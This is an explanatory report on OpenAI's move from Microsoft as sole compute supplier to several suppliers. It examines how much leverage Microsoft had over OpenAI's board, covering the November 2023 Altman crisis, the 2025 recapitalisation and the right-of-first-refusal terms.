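# OpenAI's Move to Multiple Compute Suppliers and Microsoft's Leverage over Its Board

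## OpenAI's board, its owners and its need for compute

OpenAI is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, best known for ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at most intellectual work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, and Microsoft became its largest investor and only supplier of computing power. OpenAI has since signed contracts with Oracle, CoreWeave, Google, Amazon and several chip makers, and in April 2026 Microsoft gave up the last of its exclusive rights.

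The nonprofit's directors have formal control of the company. But OpenAI relies on other firms' data centres, and those firms may be able to limit the directors' choices. How far Microsoft could do so, and whether the newer suppliers can, depends partly on who picks the directors and partly on what each side would lose if the compute supply stopped.

### Compute and the cost of moving it

"Compute" is the industry's word for the chips, data centres and power that developers use to train and run AI models. Developers usually rent it from a cloud company such as Microsoft, whose cloud is called Azure.

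Training a model takes compute in proportion to the model's size and the amount of text it learns from. A common rule of thumb is that training takes 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so it took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. An Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, might sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At that rate, one chip would need about 25 years to train GPT-3, and a thousand working together would need about nine days. Later models take far more compute. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, used over sixty times as much as GPT-3.

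Running a finished model takes roughly 2 × N operations for each token it reads or writes, where N is the model's number of parameters. That is tiny next to training, but it recurs with every question and must be done immediately. A developer that loses the chips serving its customers therefore has no product, whereas losing chips in the middle of a training run delays its work.

Moving an AI developer's work from one cloud to another is slow, for both technical and contractual reasons. The US Federal Trade Commission's staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) examines Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with the rival developer Anthropic. It warns that spending commitments and exclusivity clauses can make it harder for a developer to change clouds or use several. A developer that has promised to buy a fixed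 amount may still owe the money if it moves its work elsewhere.

A large training run needs thousands of chips joined by a very fast network, and cloud companies do not keep that many idle. A new supplier often has to build the site and secure the electricity first. Engineers then have to adapt software that they tuned for one set of machines, copy enormous datasets, and keep the live service running on the old cloud until the new one works. Answering users' requests is easier to spread across suppliers than training, because each request is small and independent of the others. A developer can therefore place new work with a new supplier well before it can move existing work off an old one.

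Microsoft's terms with OpenAI loosened in stages. In the table below, "API" means the interface through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models. The right of first refusal was Microsoft's right to supply new computing capacity before OpenAI could buy it elsewhere. OpenAI and Microsoft jointly published the October 2025 terms (OpenAI, 2025). *Microsoft wyjawia, ile zarobił na partnerstwie z OpenAI*, an article by the Polish technology site CentrumXP on Microsoft's latest annual report, covers the opening to Amazon's cloud.

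| Date | Change in the supply terms |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | Microsoft invests $1 billion and Azure becomes OpenAI's exclusive cloud |
| January 2023 | Microsoft makes a further multibillion-dollar investment; Azure stays exclusive for research, products and the API |
| June 2024 | Microsoft, Oracle and OpenAI agree to extend Azure's AI platform onto Oracle's cloud for OpenAI's use |
| January 2025 | A right of first refusal replaces Azure's exclusivity over new capacity; the API stays exclusive to Azure |
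| October 2025 | The right of first refusal ends; OpenAI commits to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services; the API stays exclusive to Azure until AGI |
| April 2026 | Microsoft gives up its remaining exclusive rights, and OpenAI can work with Amazon's cloud |

### Who appoints and removes the directors

Before October 2025 no investor had a vote on OpenAI's directors. OpenAI's 2015 founding certificate set it up as a non-stock corporation, which has no shareholders, and the sitting directors chose new directors. Most of the board changed after it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but formally the outgoing directors appointed their successors.

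The nonprofit in turn managed the for-profit subsidiary, a "capped-profit" company in which investors could earn up to a set limit and the nonprofit was entitled to anything above it. The limits were generous. Evidence about them came out in 2026, when Elon Musk, a co-founder, took OpenAI and Microsoft to trial over OpenAI's alleged betrayal of its founding mission. Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*, reported that Microsoft's target return on its $13 billion was $92 billion under the 2023 terms, and that the target was to grow by 20 per cent a year from 2025 until OpenAI met it. Microsoft therefore had a very large financial claim on a company whose board it could not elect. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024) stressed that this older structure still needed board oversight to protect the charity's interests.

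In October 2025, a recapitalisation turned the capped-profit company into OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a duty to pursue a stated mission as well as its shareholders' interests. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters and charitable assets, reviewed the plan. Each attached conditions before agreeing not to object.

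Those conditions mostly settle who controls the board. The memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) gives the Foundation's board the "sole power and authority" to appoint OpenAI Group's directors. It also gives that board the power to remove them, but doesn't describe this power as "sole". The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) also omits the word when describing the power to remove directors.

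*Our structure*, OpenAI's public account of its governance, mentions only the Foundation's power to replace directors. Not For Private Gain, a group of critics that includes a former OpenAI employee and lawyers from safety organisations, reviewed OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation. According to its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), a two-thirds vote of the shareholders can also remove directors, though shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

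Investors cannot elect a director, but acting together they can dismiss one. At closing the Foundation held 26 per cent of OpenAI Group, Microsoft roughly 27 per cent, and employees, former employees and other investors the remaining 47 per cent. If votes follow those percentages, a dismissal that the Foundation opposed would need about 67 of the other 74 points, so Microsoft's support would be necessary but not sufficient. Because the Foundation would then name the replacements, this power is close to useless for capturing the board, although it might still threaten an individual director.

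The percentages have probably changed since. Funding rounds before the closing had already diluted Microsoft's stake, which would otherwise have been 32.5 per cent. By May 2026, Luciano-Adams reported, OpenAI was valued at $852 billion and the Foundation's stake was approaching $200 billion, or a little over 23 per cent. Even that percentage may be too high, because the $200 billion may include the Foundation's warrant, a right to further shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) put the Foundation's equity at $140.2 billion at the end of 2025 and its share rights at another $26.8 billion. According to CentrumXP, Microsoft's annual report for the year to June 2026 still gave its stake as 27 per cent, worth $135 billion, but that is the October 2025 valuation, so the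 percentage may well date from then too.

Dilution makes it easier to win a shareholder vote against the Foundation's wishes, but it does not affect the Foundation's power to appoint directors, which comes from Class N stock that only the Foundation holds. OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's written approval to issue more Class N shares or to create other stock that votes on the election of directors, except Class B shares issued in an acquisition or similar deal. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N stock, and it must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to any amendment that would end the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors. A supplier that wanted a say in choosing directors would mostly have to get it from the directors themselves.

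A stock market listing could reopen some of this. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reported that OpenAI was considering one for 2027. Not For Private Gain (2026) asked the company to confirm that the Foundation's powers would remain in place after a listing.

The Foundation and OpenAI Group have nearly the same directors. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' website. Two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined both boards in July 2026. The group Not For Private Gain worried in 2025 that directors who serve on both boards might come to put the company first. It argued that the Foundation's appointment power would then mainly strengthen the directors against large shareholders such as Microsoft. This would be a problem for the charity,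 as the group intended to show, but directors who are hard to remove are also an obstacle to a supplier trying to pressure the board, whatever their motives.

### What the safety committee can stop

The Foundation's board has a Safety and Security Committee, and both attorneys general insisted that it stay with the Foundation. The committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk before it releases a model, and can halt the release even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it. California's memorandum also provides for a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over OpenAI Group's actions on safety and security. On those matters, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission, not the stockholders' financial interests. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board but can attend every meeting of OpenAI Group's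 board.

It is harder to tell whether the committee would use these powers against the company's commercial interests. Robert Weissman, of the advocacy group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the for-profit. Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial counts against the strongest version of that claim. He said that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, that its requests for more data had delayed models on other occasions, and that it had met no pushback.

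That is some evidence that the committee can slow OpenAI down. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how long those delays lasted or what they cost, and the lack of pushback may only mean that the committee asked for little. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the committee had its own staff, and OpenAI has not published its definition of "safety and security". Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the committee in September 2026, may make it more demanding. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

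Neither California's memorandum nor Delaware's published list places conditions on compute contracts. OpenAI Group does not need the Foundation's written approval to buy compute, and the directors may consider stockholders' financial interests when deciding on a purchase unless it raises a safety or security issue. The committee can stop a model from going on sale, but nothing in these conditions lets OpenAI delay paying for the data centres it rented to run the model.

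### Leverage

A supplier has leverage over the board if it can use harm, or the threat of harm, to make the directors take a decision they would otherwise reject. Persuading them does not count as leverage, nor does getting a decision they already wanted.

A supplier's most obvious means of influence is to withhold compute. It can deliver new capacity late or decline to expand, both of which are harder to challenge in court than a shutdown, but it loses sales by doing so. CentrumXP reported that Microsoft took $24.1 billion in revenue from its commercial agreements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, and that OpenAI still owed it $6 billion.

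A supplier that is also an investor can withhold money as well as compute. With a single supplier, these two threats overlapped considerably. FTC staff found that partnerships of this kind required developers to spend a large portion of the investment on the investor's own cloud. By June 2026 Microsoft had paid $11.9 billion of the $13 billion it had promised, so it had little left to withhold. An investor with a large unpaid pledge would have more leverage.

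Some contracts give a supplier a consent right, which lets it block a named kind of decision, such as a change of corporate structure. Refusing consent is easy because the supplier doesn't have to do anything and the existing arrangement continues. Microsoft was in this position before the recapitalisation.

A supplier can also hire the developer's staff, as Microsoft offered to do when the board dismissed Altman, or keep using technology it has already licensed. The October 2025 agreement extended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 and left Microsoft free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. Microsoft would therefore lose less from a dispute with OpenAI, because it could keep selling products built on OpenAI's models. The licence does OpenAI no harm while relations are good.

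Finally, a supplier can sue for breach of contract. Lawsuits are slow and usually end in a payment, but a pending one can complicate a fundraising round or a stock market listing. They also make private documents public, as the Musk trial did with internal Microsoft documents.

These means give the supplier little leverage unless the board believes it would use them. Suppose the directors expect a loss L if the supplier carries out its threat, a probability p that it will do so, and a loss C from giving way. They should give way when p × L is greater than C. L is large when OpenAI cannot replace the supplier quickly, so it matters a great deal that moving between clouds is slow. The probability p depends on whether the supplier has a legal right to act and on how much it would lose by acting. If the two companies are mutually dependent, so that each would lose heavily from a break, the board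 may reasonably suspect a bluff.

OpenAI's board might weigh L and C differently from most boards. Its directors have a duty to a mission, so they could, in principle, accept the ruin of the company if giving way would damage the mission more. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, said at the Musk trial that Microsoft's job offer "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats" to leave together, which in these terms is a rise in p. By her account, the offer also changed the directors' view of how best to pursue the mission, since holding firm might now have left them in charge of a nonprofit with almost no staff.

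## November 2023: Microsoft and the dismissal of Sam Altman

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. By Tuesday night the board had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving. OpenAI then depended on Microsoft alone for compute, so the episode is the clearest test so far of what a sole supplier could make the board do.

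Most of the evidence about Microsoft's role comes from two sets of internal documents. The Competition and Markets Authority's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) draws on the first, which the UK regulator obtained from both companies. The second became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reviewed more than 200 of those documents, though Musk's side had selected the exhibits to support his case.

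### The five days

The board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman (OpenAI's president) and Ilya Sutskever (its chief scientist) worked for the company, while Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo were independent. At the other directors' request, Sutskever had written a report accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", according to Piedmont Exedra, a Californian news site that covered the Musk trial. Sutskever and the three independent directors voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman and also removed Brockman from the board. The Competition and Markets Authority found that the decision had nothing to do with Microsoft.

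Microsoft had no vote on Altman's dismissal. Its 2019 and 2021 agreements had allowed it to appoint a director to the nonprofit's board, but it never did, and the 2023 agreements dropped the right. The consent rights it had held since 2019 covered decisions such as a merger or a change of corporate structure. Its only warning came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, whom the board had chosen as interim chief executive. She called Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman. Nadella later testified that a director should have contacted him beforehand, as Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reported.

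Brockman resigned within hours, and several researchers followed. On Sunday the board still refused to reinstate Altman and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Late that night Nadella announced that Altman would run a new research lab at Microsoft. On Monday most of OpenAI's staff signed a letter threatening to resign and join Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and stepped down. Eventually 738 of 770 employees signed, according to ITPro's *Sam Altman makes triumphant return to OpenAI after days of chaos*. On Tuesday morning Scott confirmed publicly that Microsoft would hire any OpenAI employee who wanted to join.

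That night OpenAI announced Altman's return as chief executive, without a seat on the board. The new board had three members: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman.

### Compute and money that Microsoft could have withheld

Microsoft could have badly damaged OpenAI, which trained and ran all its models in Microsoft's data centres and needed chips that were scarce everywhere. *In the battle to bring ousted founder Sam Altman back to OpenAI* (Kahn, 2023), published in Fortune on the Sunday, argued that OpenAI could not easily move to another cloud. Kahn wrote that Nadella could threaten to cut off OpenAI's compute and suspend Microsoft's next payment until the board restored Altman. OpenAI might have had a good legal claim against Microsoft, but Kahn expected the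 harm to come long before a court could hear it.

The payments mattered because Microsoft had delivered only a fraction of the $10 billion it promised OpenAI in January 2023. Albergotti (2023), in *OpenAI has received just a fraction of Microsoft’s $10 billion investment*, reported that the money was due in tranches and that a significant portion was cloud compute instead of cash. OpenAI needed both. It had lost $540 million in 2022 on revenue of less than $30 million, according to documents seen by Fortune. By late 2023 it was reportedly taking in about $80 million a month, but Kahn could not tell whether it would survive without Microsoft's cash.

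The prospect of Microsoft's money had already influenced OpenAI's managers. Murati wrote in notes from 2022 that the goal people cited most often inside the company was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott wanted OpenAI to reach that figure before Microsoft made its next investment, and OpenAI expanded its sales and marketing in response. But this account does not mention the board, and persuading managers to sell more is much easier than forcing directors to reverse a decision.

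There is no public evidence that Microsoft threatened to cut off OpenAI's compute or withhold its funding in November 2023. The closest is a Forbes report, relayed by Fortune (2023) that weekend, that investors were planning with Microsoft to threaten lawsuits and withhold computing resources. This was a second-hand account of a plan, and nothing released since shows that anyone made such a threat to the directors. The UK regulator's published decision and GeekWire's account of the court documents don't mention one, although Musk's lawyers had strong reason to produce evidence of a threat if it existed.

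The absence is not conclusive, because the Competition and Markets Authority removed confidential passages before publishing. It concluded that controlling OpenAI's compute gave Microsoft "a means to exert significant pressure", but it blacked out most of the examples. Its evidence included a strategy document that Microsoft's senior managers had prepared in August 2023, less than three months before the dismissal, but the public version does not disclose the options they were considering. The directors could also have recognized the danger without any message from Microsoft, and Kahn had explained it in a national magazine while they were still deciding.

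In its known conduct that weekend, Microsoft mostly offered reassurance. Nadella testified that he tried to assure customers that their services would continue. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff on the Saturday that Microsoft "remains fully committed to our partnership". These reassurances may have been partly for show, but Microsoft also had good reasons to keep supplying OpenAI with computing power. It had built OpenAI's models into Windows, Office and GitHub, its service for programmers. Nadella told the court that Microsoft could not build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI. It had therefore diverted scarce computing power from its own AI teams and taken on "a massive dependency on OpenAI", GeekWire reported from the trial.

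Microsoft's licence would have let it keep running OpenAI's existing models after a break with the company. But Microsoft most wanted to keep OpenAI's researchers, whom it needed to develop the next models. Cutting off OpenAI's compute, or even threatening to, would have given them another reason to leave for Google or a start-up.

### The offer to hire OpenAI's staff

Microsoft's actual response began on Saturday morning, when Nadella texted Altman that he had "one idea". That evening, Nadella forwarded a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president and top lawyer. Smith wrote that Microsoft had done the legal work for a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and could file the papers as soon as the state office opened on Monday. RAI stood for "responsible artificial intelligence".

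Microsoft estimated that absorbing OpenAI's team would cost roughly $25 billion in pay and unvested equity, a figure Nadella confirmed in a deposition. That is about $32 million per employee and nearly twice Microsoft's $13 billion commitment to OpenAI. Nadella said that hiring the team was "definitely not my preferred thing", but that the worst outcome would have been losing them to Microsoft's competitors.

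Salesforce also tried to recruit OpenAI's staff. Its chief executive, Marc Benioff, offered to match the pay of anyone who left OpenAI, according to Fortune (2023). But a researcher who went to Salesforce would have had to leave OpenAI's models behind. Microsoft already owned the machines that OpenAI's staff used, including supercomputers built for them. It also had a licence to OpenAI's technology, exclusive except for OpenAI's own rights and certain exclusions, including one for AGI. Under the 2023 agreement, Microsoft could place 20 of its employees inside OpenAI, so some of its engineers might have known the technology first-hand.

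Microsoft's job offer was believable because it had the licence and the compute. If OpenAI's staff had joined, Microsoft could have continued much of OpenAI's work in a subsidiary that the nonprofit did not govern. The board's legal control of OpenAI and its rights over any future AGI would then have had little practical effect.

Nadella had told the journalist Kara Swisher in a podcast interview that Microsoft was "below them, above them and around them", referring to OpenAI. At the trial, Musk's lawyer put the remark to him as a possible sign that Microsoft controlled OpenAI. Nadella replied that he had been talking about the technology, and that Microsoft would still have had a position in it if OpenAI had imploded. That may well be what he meant, but it would have been little comfort to the directors, because it implied that Microsoft could manage without them.

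Compute therefore gave Microsoft leverage even if it never threatened to take any away from OpenAI, because it could offer the same compute to OpenAI's staff. This would have been expensive, but Microsoft would have gained a research team without breaking a contract or switching off a service. It could also describe the offer, fairly honestly, as a way to limit the damage.

Toner's testimony fits this account. She told the court that Microsoft's involvement made the staff's threat more credible and gave Altman "significantly more leverage to demand his own reinstatement", Luciano-Adams reported. As one of the four directors who made the decision, she was among the few who could know how they reasoned. But she testified two and a half years after losing her seat, and may have been inclined to look for a cause outside the board.

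The change she described in the directors' thinking about the mission is more revealing. A board worried mainly about safety might have tolerated its staff scattering, since that would probably have slowed the work. It had much less reason to hold out if the staff would all resume the same work at Microsoft, outside the nonprofit's control.

Sutskever's testimony partly supports hers. He said he voted to bring Altman back because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI, and he called the decision "a Hail Mary". According to Piedmont Exedra, however, he blamed the instability on the dismissal and did not single out Microsoft.

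The revolt also started before the offer. In an email that weekend, Scott wrote that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman that they would resign. Some of these employees stood to lose money if Altman did not return. Investors had been negotiating to buy employees' stakes at an $86 billion valuation, and Kahn reported that the investors were threatening to pull out. The staff letter appeared a day before Scott publicly promised everyone a job, although the signatories already named Microsoft as their destination and presumably expected to be welcome there.

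Whatever Microsoft did, many employees would probably have threatened to leave. Without its offer, though, they would have had to split up among rival companies or wait for Altman to raise money and find chips for a new one, and the directors might have guessed that many would stay. The Competition and Markets Authority's reading of the evidence seems fair. It called Microsoft "an influential actor, rather than a driver" of the events, and thought that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but it also credited Altman, his executives and the staff.

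Nadella denied demanding that OpenAI reinstate Altman, according to People Matters, a business publication. He testified that he wanted to help the board "get control of their own employees". His account is hard to reconcile with a Fortune (2023) report of 19 November, based on unnamed sources, that Microsoft was working with two other investors, Thrive Capital and Tiger Global, to reinstate Altman and replace the board. The UK regulator, which had the internal documents, found that Microsoft actively supported Altman's return but had hardly any direct contact with the directors. Nadella's denial could therefore be literally true. Microsoft did not need to make demands of the board because 738 employees were already doing so and saying they would go to Microsoft.

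### Microsoft's say over the new directors

Microsoft was more direct about who should replace the departing directors, though it still went through Altman. On the Tuesday, while negotiating his return, Altman exchanged messages with Nadella and Scott, and later with Smith, and at one point asked whether a particular candidate would be acceptable to them. The court first released these messages with the candidates' names redacted. An unredacted version emerged when Nadella appeared at the trial in May 2026, and GeekWire reported on it.

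Nadella and Scott both opposed Diane Greene, a former chief executive of Google Cloud, and Scott's response was "strong strong no". Scott suggested Bing Gordon, a video game executive, but dropped the idea when Nadella pointed out that Gordon had been a director of Amazon for 14 years. Neither candidate joined the board. Nadella testified that he objected to them because of their ties to companies that competed with Microsoft in AI. Google and Amazon were also two of the largest alternative suppliers of compute, so both candidates might have had useful contacts if OpenAI had wanted to buy elsewhere.

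The three Microsoft executives also suggested at least ten other people. Most were current or former business executives, including Ursula Burns, who had run Xerox, and Anne Sweeney, a former president of Disney-ABC Television Group. Only Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation whom Nadella had suggested, became a director, in March 2024.

Summers joined the board despite Microsoft's objections. Smith called him "so mercurial" and thought the choice too risky. Altman replied that he would accept Summers to save the company, and asked whether the others could live with it. Nadella asked for Summers' phone number. D'Angelo stayed on the board, although he had voted for the dismissal that Microsoft was helping to undo.

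At the trial, Nadella said that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had sought his views and that the board could have ignored those views. The messages support the first claim, since they show Altman asking for his opinion. The second is legally correct, because the outgoing directors made the appointments. The UK regulator likewise found that Microsoft's role in choosing the board was "not decisive", though it blacked out part of its reasoning. Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff told reporters that Nadella had confirmed personally vetting and approving the new directors. That seems exaggerated, because Summers was appointed over Smith's objection, even if Nadella was content with Summers in the end.

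Although the directors were free to ignore Microsoft, they were in a weaker position than usual to do so that Tuesday. They were about to give way over Altman because their staff might leave for Microsoft, so it would have been hard to insist on someone its chief executive had refused. It is not known whether they would have tried. The messages show that Altman wanted Microsoft's approval, but they don't show whether he passed its objections on to the directors, or whether the directors had wanted Greene or Gordon in the first place.

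Microsoft's preferences also affected the expertise it looked for in directors. Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of his suggestions had a background in AI safety. Nadella answered that he had not thought safety was the problem, and that the board needed enough maturity "to make sure that OpenAI doesn't blow up". This was a reasonable concern for an investor after a week in which OpenAI had nearly collapsed. But the directors who dismissed Altman had been appointed to protect OpenAI's mission, and a compute supplier has no particular reason to choose directors for that purpose.

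Microsoft also pushed for a presence at OpenAI's board meetings and in December 2023 gained the right to send a non-voting observer. The observer could have warned Microsoft of another dismissal but could not have blocked it. Microsoft gave up the position in July 2024, citing "significant progress" at OpenAI, according to Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (2024).

### The British inquiry and the Musk verdict

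The Competition and Markets Authority opened its inquiry in December 2023 because Microsoft's part in Altman's return suggested that it might have gained control of OpenAI. British merger law distinguishes between "material influence", the ability to affect a company's policy, and "de facto control", the ability to determine it. Microsoft acknowledged that it had been able to exert material influence since 2019. In March 2025 the regulator decided that this influence was strong but fell short of control, and that it therefore had no power to review the partnership. It based this partly on OpenAI's reduced reliance on Microsoft for compute by then, so the decision does not settle how much control Microsoft had during the crisis.

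Musk's lawsuit did not settle it either. He accused OpenAI of breaching a charitable trust and Microsoft of aiding and abetting the breach, and he sought as much as $150 billion. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that he had sued too late. They did not rule on the merits of his complaint (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Because the claims against OpenAI had failed, the jurors never had to decide whether Microsoft had aided a breach (Law360, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*). The trial put Microsoft's messages on the public record but produced no finding about them. Musk called the verdict a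 "terrible precedent" and vowed to appeal (PBS, 2026).

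## From exclusive supply to first refusal, 2024 to early 2025

After the crisis of November 2023, both companies had reasons to loosen Azure's exclusivity. OpenAI needed more compute than Microsoft was supplying, and Microsoft was wary of spending much more on a single partner. They agreed to a one-off exception in June 2024, and Microsoft announced a general change in January 2025.

### Why both companies wanted looser terms

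OpenAI expected to spend at least $5.4 billion on compute by the end of 2024 and estimated that it would spend $37.5 billion in 2029, according to New York Times reporting quoted in Slashdot's *Is the Microsoft-OpenAI 'Bromance' Beginning to Fray?*. Employees complained that Microsoft was not providing enough computing power, and some said it would be to blame if another company built human-level AI first.

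Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, told shareholders that Microsoft was too slow, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly turns to Oracle*, which relayed a report by the news site The Information. Altman was worried about xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which was building a very large data centre in Memphis. Microsoft planned to give OpenAI about 300,000 of Nvidia's latest chips in Wisconsin and Atlanta by the end of 2025, and Altman asked it to speed up the Wisconsin site.

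Instead, construction in Wisconsin fell months behind schedule, partly because contractors had poured concrete unevenly. Altman confronted Noelle Walsh, who oversaw Microsoft's data centre construction, at a meeting in mid-2024, according to Deep News' *What Is Microsoft Thinking as OpenAI Backs Oracle?* (2025), a summary of later reporting by The Information. She told him the causes of the delay were outside Microsoft's control.

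Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, and her team also warned that building everything OpenAI asked for could leave Microsoft with data centres that never earned back their cost. In the autumn of 2023 Nadella had seemed open to investing billions more, but he changed his mind after the board dismissed Altman, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft reconsidered OpenAI investment strategy after Altman's brief ouster*. In March 2024 Microsoft paid at least $650 million to hire most of the staff of Inflection, a rival developer. Regulators were also investigating accusations that Microsoft controlled OpenAI, and Nadella was sensitive to those accusations.

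To OpenAI, a supplier that cannot build fast enough looks much like one that is withholding compute to pressure the board. Most of the public evidence suggests that Microsoft could not build fast enough. It told investors in July 2024 that "we are constrained on AI capacity", as the FTC staff report noted, and some Azure executives believed that no cloud company could meet OpenAI's timetable. Some doubt remains because the Competition and Markets Authority also cited Microsoft's redacted August 2023 strategy document as evidence of its power over OpenAI's compute supply.

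### The Oracle exception of June 2024

On 11 June 2024 Oracle (2024) announced that Oracle, Microsoft and OpenAI would extend Azure's AI platform onto Oracle's cloud to give OpenAI more capacity, so OpenAI would run Microsoft's software on Oracle's machines. OpenAI quickly clarified that it would use them for "inference and other needs" (inference means running finished models). The Decoder's *OpenAI adds AI capacity in the Oracle cloud* reported that OpenAI would still do all pre-training (the first and usually largest stage of training) of its most advanced models on supercomputers built with Microsoft.

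Accounts differ on whether Oracle's customer was OpenAI or Microsoft. Hughes's *Oracle confirms Microsoft is using its cloud infrastructure to support OpenAI* reports that Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, told investors that Oracle had reserved as much as half of a very large data centre for Microsoft. CRN's *As Oracle Inks Partnerships With OpenAI, Google Cloud* covers the same call but does not name the buyer, quoting Ellison only as saying that Oracle had "sold about half of that data center for a period of time".

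The stronger evidence suggests that the customer was OpenAI. In its financial results that day, Oracle (2024) listed a contract "with Open AI" among more than 30 AI sales contracts worth over $12.5 billion in total, and described its cooperation with Microsoft separately. The New York Times also reported that Microsoft had agreed to an exception in OpenAI's contract that let OpenAI sign a roughly $10 billion deal with Oracle. Oracle's description is not wholly reliable, because it said the contract was "to train ChatGPT", which seems to conflict with OpenAI's clarification. Still, a seller is more likely to misdescribe how a customer will use its machines than to misidentify the customer.

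Some of the confusion may come from arrangements that the companies considered but did not adopt. Holmes and Gardizy's *Microsoft and Oracle Discussed Sharing AI Servers to Solve Shortage* reports that the two companies had discussed renting servers from each other when either ran short. Siegler's *The Stargate Data Center Layer Cake* explains that Microsoft could have rented the servers at Oracle's site in Abilene, Texas, and passed them on to OpenAI, but declined.

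OpenAI was Oracle's customer, so it had its own contract to enforce. If Microsoft had been the customer instead, it could have decided how much of Oracle's capacity OpenAI received. Microsoft still supplied the software and earned Azure revenue from the deal. More importantly, OpenAI had needed Microsoft's permission, so Microsoft in effect had a consent right over the deal.

### The January 2025 terms

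In the summer of 2024, according to Deep News, Hood and Friar worked out a more general rule under which Microsoft could either meet OpenAI's new requests for capacity or let OpenAI find another supplier. Both companies had described the planned changes to the Competition and Markets Authority by mid-October, judging by the submissions the authority cites. Microsoft announced the changes on 21 January 2025, the day OpenAI unveiled Stargate, a data centre venture with Oracle and others.

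Under the announced changes, Microsoft gave up exclusivity over new capacity in exchange for a right of first refusal. It also approved OpenAI's plans to build additional capacity, "primarily for research and training of models". The British regulator described this approval as a set of waivers, so OpenAI already had the permission it needed for those projects.

Microsoft kept its exclusive rights over the API, so OpenAI could not use another company's compute to run it. OpenAI also made what Microsoft called a "new, large Azure commitment", but did not publish the amount. The revenue-sharing agreement continued, so Microsoft could earn money from OpenAI's growth without paying for all the data centres behind it. Deep News put Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue at 20 per cent, while Data Center Dynamics put it at a quarter.

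### How the right of first refusal worked

Under a typical right of first refusal, a buyer first gets an offer from an outside seller, and the holder of the right can then take the business by matching it. Microsoft's right seems to have started from OpenAI's needs instead. The Competition and Markets Authority blacked out the detailed rules, but its description and Deep News' account suggest roughly this sequence:

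1. OpenAI tells Microsoft how much new capacity it needs, and when.
2. Microsoft decides whether to supply all of it, some of it or none.
3. OpenAI buys from Microsoft whatever Microsoft has agreed to supply.
4. OpenAI can buy any shortfall from other companies, but cannot use it to run the API.

If OpenAI wanted 1,000 megawatts of new capacity and Microsoft offered 600, OpenAI could buy the other 400 from Oracle and use it to train models or run ChatGPT. Under the old exclusive terms, OpenAI would have been limited to the 600 unless Microsoft granted an exception.

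The right of first refusal greatly reduced the loss that Microsoft could impose on OpenAI by refusing to supply new capacity. To use invented figures, suppose the capacity would earn OpenAI $4 billion a year, after costs, for five years. Under exclusivity, a refusal would cost OpenAI $20 billion. Under the right of first refusal, if Microsoft took three months to refuse and OpenAI then bought the same capacity elsewhere, the delay would cost about $1 billion, plus any difference in price. Directors would therefore concede much less to avoid a refusal under the new terms.

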